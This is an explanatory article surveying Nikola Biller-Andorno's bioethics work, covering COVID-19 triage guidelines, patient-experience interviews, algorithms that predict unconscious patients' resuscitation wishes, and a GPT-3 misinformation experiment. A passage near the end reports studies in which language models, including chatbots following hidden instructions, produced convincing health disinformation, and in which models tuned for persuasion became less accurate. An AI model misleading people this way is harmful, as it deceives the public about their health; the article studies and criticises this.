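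The guidelines differed on whether doctors should consider long-term survival. Suppose two patients are equally likely to survive intensive care, but one has a cancer that will probably kill her within two years. Under the Swiss and Austrian guidelines, which considered only short-term survival, both have an equal claim to the ventilator. The German and Italian guidelines allowed doctors to consider long-term prospects, which could favour the patient without cancer.

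Age was also disputed. The Italian society of intensive care doctors wrote that an age limit might eventually be necessary. The Swiss guideline rejected age as a criterion in itself, but excluded patients over 85 from intensive care once no beds were free. Joebges and Biller-Andorno suggested helping people to plan their care in advance, because many patients with a poor outlook might choose good palliative care over a ventilator. That could mean fewer hard choices, as long as nobody presses old people to give up their place in intensive care.

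The authors wrote that the overlap between the guidelines "inspires confidence in the robustness of the core". Agreement is good evidence when people reach it independently, but these guidelines came mostly from intensive care doctors in neighbouring countries who had read much the same literature and were writing within weeks of each other. If they shared a blind spot, for example about disabled people whose prognosis looks worse on a standard scale, six guidelines could repeat it. Doctors have largely agreed on a mistaken view before, when they thought they should hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient.

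Biller-Andorno had made a similar point in 2014, when critics of the mammography report appealed to the consensus of leading experts. She and Jüni replied that they had not helped to build that consensus and were glad of the unprejudiced perspective this gave them. Their reply seems hard to reconcile with the weight given to consensus in 2020. One possible explanation is that trials can show that experts are wrong about screening but can't settle who deserves a ventilator, so fair deliberation is the best test available for that question.

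Fair deliberation has to include the people whose lives are at stake, and Joebges and Biller-Andorno acknowledged that haste may have prevented full participation. For *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (2021), Kuylen, Kim and colleagues held workshops with 22 members of the British public because they thought legitimate guidelines must consider the public's moral intuitions. Joebges and Biller-Andorno's sample of six was also small, whereas the review *Among equity and dignity* collected 42 European guidelines, seven of them from the United Kingdom.

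Biller-Andorno returned to the limits of public health measures in *Proportionality: A Guiding Principle in Public Health Law, Ethics, and Policy* (2026), an Oxford University Press volume that she edited with Julian März, Corine Mouton-Dorey and Stéphanie Dagron. A measure is proportionate if it suits its purpose, goes no further than necessary and brings benefits that justify its burdens. A ban on care home visits, for example, may slow an infection but still be disproportionate if masks and rapid tests would protect residents almost as well, or if a resident dies alone for the sake of a very small reduction in risk.

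### Patients' own accounts

Judging whether a burden is justified requires knowing what it is like for the people who bear it. The Board's calculation depended on the number it chose to represent how badly women feel after a false alarm, but that number conveys little about what they go through. Interviews can provide this information, and Biller-Andorno's group has also used them to study AI in resuscitation decisions.

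Her work on patients' experiences includes DIPEx Switzerland, part of an international network that began in Oxford. The name stands for Database of Individual Patient Experiences. Researchers choose a condition and look for people who differ in age, background and stage of illness. They ask each person to tell their story in their own words, then ask more specific questions, and record the conversation on video or audio. After the participants approve the material, the researchers sort it by theme and publish extracts on a free website. Patients and relatives can use the extracts to prepare for what may come, and teachers can use them with medical students.

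Patients' accounts can show doctors what they have failed to measure. A cancer drug trial may record survival, nausea and infections, but a patient may explain that the worst part was being too tired to read to her children. Researchers can then measure fatigue in the next trial. Biller-Andorno has also worked on the use of patients' stories in "learning health systems", which use experience from everyday care to improve it. If several patients describe going home without understanding their tablets, a hospital can rewrite its instructions and check whether fewer patients return to hospital.

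Interviews cannot show how common an experience is. Researchers choose participants for variety, so three unhappy patients out of thirty do not mean that a tenth of all patients are unhappy. Interviews also leave out patients who have died, and may leave out those who are very ill, ashamed or short of time.

A patient's story also cannot show whether a treatment worked, and overdiagnosis is the clearest example. A woman whose life was saved by screening and a woman who had an operation for a harmless cancer will probably both say that screening saved their lives. Both are sincere, and neither they nor the interviewer can tell which of them is right. Only a comparison of large groups can show that some of these operations were unnecessary. A website that published such stories without the figures could reinforce the beliefs that Biller-Andorno and Jüni wanted to correct.

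Biller-Andorno is also deputy director of ITINERARE, the University of Zurich's research programme on rare diseases. These diseases often affect too few patients for large trials, which makes careful accounts from individuals more valuable. These accounts are also harder to publish safely, since neighbours may recognise the only person in the region with a particular disease even if the researchers leave out the name.

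## Artificial intelligence in medicine: argument, interviews and an experiment

Interviews can record what patients want only while they can speak. Suppose a man of 76 lies unconscious in intensive care after a severe stroke. He has left no written instructions, and his doctors need to know whether to attempt resuscitation if his heart stops. His wife thinks he would want them to try. His daughter remembers him saying he never wanted to live "like that", but he was talking about a neighbour with dementia, and she isn't sure the remark applies to his stroke.

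In many countries, when a patient cannot make a medical decision, the family should decide as the patient would have decided. They may not simply choose what they prefer, or even what they think is best for the patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) explains this principle, called substituted judgment. In preference prediction, an algorithm would help the family work out what the patient would have chosen. Biller-Andorno has published on the idea since 2019.

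### What the algorithm would predict

The idea predates her work on it. In 2007 David Wendler of the US National Institutes of Health and two colleagues built a simple indicator from published surveys of what people want at the end of life. In hypothetical cases, the indicator matched patients' own choices about 78% of the time, as did their relatives, according to Bioethics Today. Annette Rid and Wendler made a fuller proposal in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, large surveys would link people's treatment choices to characteristics such as age, education and religion, and a statistical model would estimate what a particular patient would choose.

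*Algorithm-Aided prediction of patient preferences* (Biller-Andorno and Biller, 2019), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, discussed using algorithms to predict what patients would want in decisions about resuscitation, organ donation and the choice between curative and palliative care. Relatives often get such decisions wrong by the patient's own standards, and both they and doctors may be short of time, under stress or influenced by their own interests. Biller-Andorno and Biller thought that decision support might help. According to the opening passage in IBME's *Nikola Biller-Andorno publishes in the New England Journal of Medicine*, they also wrote that it would be surprising if commercial products took long to appear, a forecast that turned out to be too optimistic.

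In *Up close and personal*, Biller-Andorno (2021) explained why she took up the subject. As the only ethicist among the fellows at the Collegium Helveticum, she felt the others expected her to worry about AI and to support her worries with grand theories. She preferred to work on a possible tool, because building something and taking it apart shows its weaknesses.

The first difficulty was deciding what the tool should predict. It could predict the resuscitation status in a patient's record, the status the patient would have wanted, or the one doctor and patient would have agreed on after talking. It could also predict whether staff would attempt resuscitation, or which decision would be best for the patient. These can all differ. If a doctor entered "resuscitate" for the man with the stroke because nobody had time to ask, an algorithm trained on such records would learn to predict what doctors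 enter when they are short of time.

In *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, published online in 2021, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues decided that the AI should predict the resuscitation status a patient would have wanted after careful, well-informed thought. They therefore rejected existing hospital entries as training data. Trained staff would first have to talk to many patients about what resuscitation can achieve and record their choices. They would also need to record what might explain those choices, such as quality of life, religious beliefs and a sense of obligation to others.

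In the more ambitious version, patients would also say how their choice depends on the likely result. One person might want resuscitation only if the chance of leaving hospital alive were above 30%, and another only if the risk of severe mental impairment were low. For the man with the stroke, the system would first estimate his chances, then find similar patients and calculate what share of them would choose resuscitation at those odds. His doctors might learn that 70% of similar patients would decline it, but they would still have to find out whether he was more like the 30% who would choose it.

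### Relatives, doctors and bias

Ferrario, Gloeckler and Biller-Andorno (2023), in *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences*, considered how such a system could be introduced on a hospital ward. Andrea Ferrario works on AI at ETH Zurich, and Sophie Gloeckler was a colleague at the Zurich institute. The three noted that nobody had yet used a predictor in clinical practice, and thought this was probably because the field lacked a structured approach to the problems. They proposed treating a predictor as a "sociotechnical system", meaning the software and the people and routines around it, and dealing with each problem at the stage of development where it arises. Bias, for instance, can enter when researchers choose the training data, and again when a tired doctor reads the result.

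In *It takes a village to build a good algorithm*, a blog post about the article, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and Gloeckler (2022) wanted clinicians, computer scientists, designers and ethicists to build the tool with patients and with people who had already made decisions for a relative. They were thinking of intensive care patients with neither a written directive nor a relative who could reliably say what the patient wanted.

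The main dispute was about relatives. Ferrario, Gloeckler and Biller-Andorno wanted doctors and relatives to be able to see the prediction, with explanations, if they wished. Two commentators objected that relatives should give their own view, influenced as little as possible by AI. This is a good objection, because if the wife sees "70% would decline" before anyone asks her, she may stop trying to remember what her husband was like. The doctors will then hear the same prediction from the AI and from her, and treat it as two pieces of evidence.

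A hospital could avoid much of this by asking the family first and showing them the prediction afterwards. Relatives may not accept being excluded. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) summed up relatives' attitude in the subtitle of *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*: "Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They ...".

Another commentator worried that if AI is used because relatives' judgments are biased, doctors might come to overrule relatives, and perhaps even patients who can still decide for themselves. A third commentary warned of "AI paternalism", in which a machine takes over the role of the doctor who knows best. *AI knows best?* (2023), the reply to these commentaries, lists paternalism in its subtitle among the traps to avoid.

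The 2021 resuscitation paper had already set limits relevant to this worry. The system should have only an advisory role and never replace a conversation with the patient, the family or the team. Staff must ask patients who recover the ability to decide. Users would need training, partly because a doctor who dreads talking to a distressed family could use the prediction to avoid the conversation. Biller-Andorno and colleagues also acknowledged that it may be hard to keep the system in an advisory role. They left open whether doctors would be obliged to rely on AI if it became clearly more accurate than people.

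### How far to go

The best case for going further is how hospitals decide now. The resuscitation paper cites a national audit which found that almost 40,000 patients a year in England received an order against resuscitation without their own consent or their families' knowledge. When doctors do ask relatives, the relatives often have to guess, and may agonise over being solely responsible for the answer. A second opinion slightly more accurate than their guesses could spare some patients unwanted treatment and save others who wanted to live.

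Supporters of prediction also answer the charge that it treats people as statistics. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed adapting a language model to the individual patient, using material such as the patient's own writing. They defended the approach again in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). What the man with the stroke wrote to a friend when his brother was dying may predict his wishes better than his age and education do.

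People often write for an audience, and many old people leave little writing behind. The family can read clear letters without a computer, and if the letters are vague, the model may produce a confident answer from very little evidence. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) also rejects these personalised predictors, but it does not oppose prediction altogether, since its subtitle promises a better AI-based solution.

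The case against all prediction applies even to a perfect guess at what the man would have said. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting decisions they have made, and he never made this one. The usual reply is that his wife has to guess too, but he may have wanted her to decide, even at the risk of a mistake, because she knows him and will have to live with the result. Anyone drawn to the ethics of care, on which Biller-Andorno wrote her philosophy thesis, should take that possibility seriously.

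One solution would be to ask people in advance whether they want an algorithm consulted. Those who answer could also write a full directive, but a short instruction such as "ask my wife, and use the computer if she is unsure" is much easier to write than instructions for every kind of brain damage. In 2021 Biller-Andorno and Armin Biller also described the Advance Care Compass, a digital tool for preparing directives. In the 2022 post, prediction is for patients whom such tools have not reached.

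About 30% of patients unpredictably change their wishes about end-of-life care, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026). This is a problem for any method that relies on what someone wanted earlier, including a written directive.

### A first test with machine learning

In September 2025, researchers published *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, which they called the first proof of concept of a predictor built with machine learning. They used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland about whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained three models: one on demographic data, one on information likely to be in a hospital record, and one that also included more about personal preferences. They repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the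 rest.

The models were correct up to 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' own partners. This supports the argument that relatives need help, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in describing relatives as no more reliable than chance. In the 2007 comparison, relatives matched the patients in 78% of cases.

An accuracy of 70.6% still means a wrong answer for about three people in ten. How good that is depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time. The errors also differ in their consequences, since a wrong "yes" leads to unwanted chest compressions and perhaps survival with brain damage, while a wrong "no" leads to the death of someone who wanted to live.

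The survey answers also fall short of the training data Biller-Andorno and her co-authors had asked for, which was choices people made after a careful conversation. They wanted that conversation because many people overestimate how often resuscitation works. A model that accurately predicts survey answers may therefore predict choices based on this mistake.

### Eleven interviews about resuscitation

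For the 2021 paper, the researchers interviewed seven doctors and four nurses at a Swiss university hospital in summer 2019. They chose people with different levels of seniority from emergency care, internal medicine, intensive care, surgery and palliative care. Each interview lasted 25 to 45 minutes and covered how staff currently decide on resuscitation and what they thought of AI support.

Staff described many failures in how the hospital handled resuscitation decisions, although it had recorded resuscitation status electronically since 2013, had about 120,000 such decisions on file and offered patients professional help with planning their care. Junior doctors under pressure sometimes decided alone. Some notes recorded plans to talk to the patient later, but the conversation never took place. Intensive care and other departments used different computer systems, so a refusal of resuscitation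 could get lost when a patient moved between them. One interviewee had entered a patient's refusal, but the surgeon said that it was "not possible". The interviewee also remarked that deaths after an operation don't look good in the statistics.

These accounts are the most useful part of the study, because even a few interviews can show that a problem exists and how it comes about. The hospital could fix several of the problems they describe without AI. Shared software would prevent some refusals from being lost, and protected time would give junior doctors a chance to ask.

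The evidence on attitudes to AI is more limited. The paper reports "considerable openness" among clinicians, who saw AI as a second opinion or a reason to start a conversation. One interviewee liked the idea of telling a touchy colleague that the tool had given a different answer, which would be easier than disagreeing in person. But all three quotations the paper uses to illustrate the strengths of AI come from this interviewee, who also called such tools "very exciting stuff".

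Others were more careful. One would use a prediction as a prompt to read the chart or talk to someone, and wanted to understand how the tool worked. Another said the tool would be useless in an emergency, because running to the nurses' station to look it up would take a minute and, by this person's estimate, reduce the patient's chance of survival by a tenth. A third mentioned very ill patients who want to live until a certain event, such as a granddaughter's wedding in May, which an algorithm could easily miss.

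These interviews, like those with patients, cannot show how common an opinion is. The researchers called the study a pilot and described the comments on AI as brainstorming, since nobody had used such a system. They interviewed no patients or relatives, whose views they said would be essential.

### True and false messages from GPT-3

Biller-Andorno's best-known experiment on AI is about public health information. Giovanni Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Federico Germani published it in *Science Advances* in 2023 as *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. It is part of the work for which the three shared the 2025 Geneva award. GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

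The researchers collected true and false tweets by real Twitter users and had GPT-3 write others. The topics included vaccines and autism, COVID-19, homeopathy for cancer, and climate change. The 697 participants then judged whether each tweet was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it.

| Type of tweet | Written by people | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True tweets that participants recognised as true | 72% | 84% |
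| False tweets that participants recognised as false | 92% | 89% |

GPT-3 therefore did better than Twitter users both at informing people and at misleading them. The difference was 12 percentage points for true tweets and 3 for false ones, with participants failing to recognize 11% of GPT-3's false tweets as false, compared with 8% of the human ones. The smaller difference could still matter if someone spreads millions of messages. When participants tried to tell which tweets came from the AI, they did about as well as if they had guessed at random.

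The title overstates what the experiment showed. The human tweets came from ordinary users, many of whom write carelessly, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 explained vaccines better than a good health authority would. The participants also knew they were looking for false statements, while people scrolling through their phones usually aren't looking for them. The experiment measured whether participants recognised a falsehood, not whether it changed what they believed or did about their health.

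GPT-3 is now a very old model, and later research has examined dangers that cannot be seen in a single tweet. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five newer chatbots hidden instructions to answer health questions falsely in a scientific tone. Of 100 answers, 88 contained disinformation. Four chatbots complied every time, and the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so in 8 of 20 answers. GPT-3 had failed to produce false text for roughly a fifth of the Zurich group's requests for it, so newer models were not reliably harder to misuse.

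Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in conversations about politics between 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and instructions designed to make the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. The size of the effect may be different for health topics. But a conversation can respond to a person's particular doubts, which makes it potentially more useful for a health authority and more dangerous when used by someone spreading lies.

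### Her recent work on prediction

In October 2025, Biller-Andorno returned to the subject of unconscious patients in *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025), written with a group that included Giovanna Brandi and Emanuela Keller. She and her co-authors reported that no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the first was proposed. They attributed this to a "substitutive design fallacy" rather than to the known ethical and technical problems. In their view, researchers had tried to build a computerised copy of an advance directive, with a few general preferences meant to apply in every situation. Such a copy has the same weakness as a directive, because general statements seldom fit the decision at hand.

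Ferrario, Gloeckler and Biller-Andorno had given a different explanation in 2023, when they thought the field lacked a structured approach to its ethical and practical problems. The new paper is about what would help in a particular ward, using intensive care for severe brain injuries as its example. There, a family may have to decide about an operation within hours, and about continuing life support days later, when the doctors know more. A single prediction of "wants treatment" or "does not" would help little with either decision. The man with the stroke might accept two weeks on a ventilator for a fair chance of talking again, but refuse to stay on it once that chance had gone.

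The criticism of the earlier designs is convincing, but the paper rules out other causes too quickly. The first machine-learning predictor appeared only a month before the paper and was wrong about three times in ten, which is reason enough for a hospital to wait. The University of Zurich's summary, DIZH's *What is important to patients in intensive care?*, is more cautious and describes significant ethical and practical challenges remaining before routine use.

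In 2021 Biller-Andorno wrote that a simple statistical score might be enough, or that AI might find patterns nobody had expected. She also raised the possibility that "we'll fail altogether" and that talking to patients and relatives would remain the best method.
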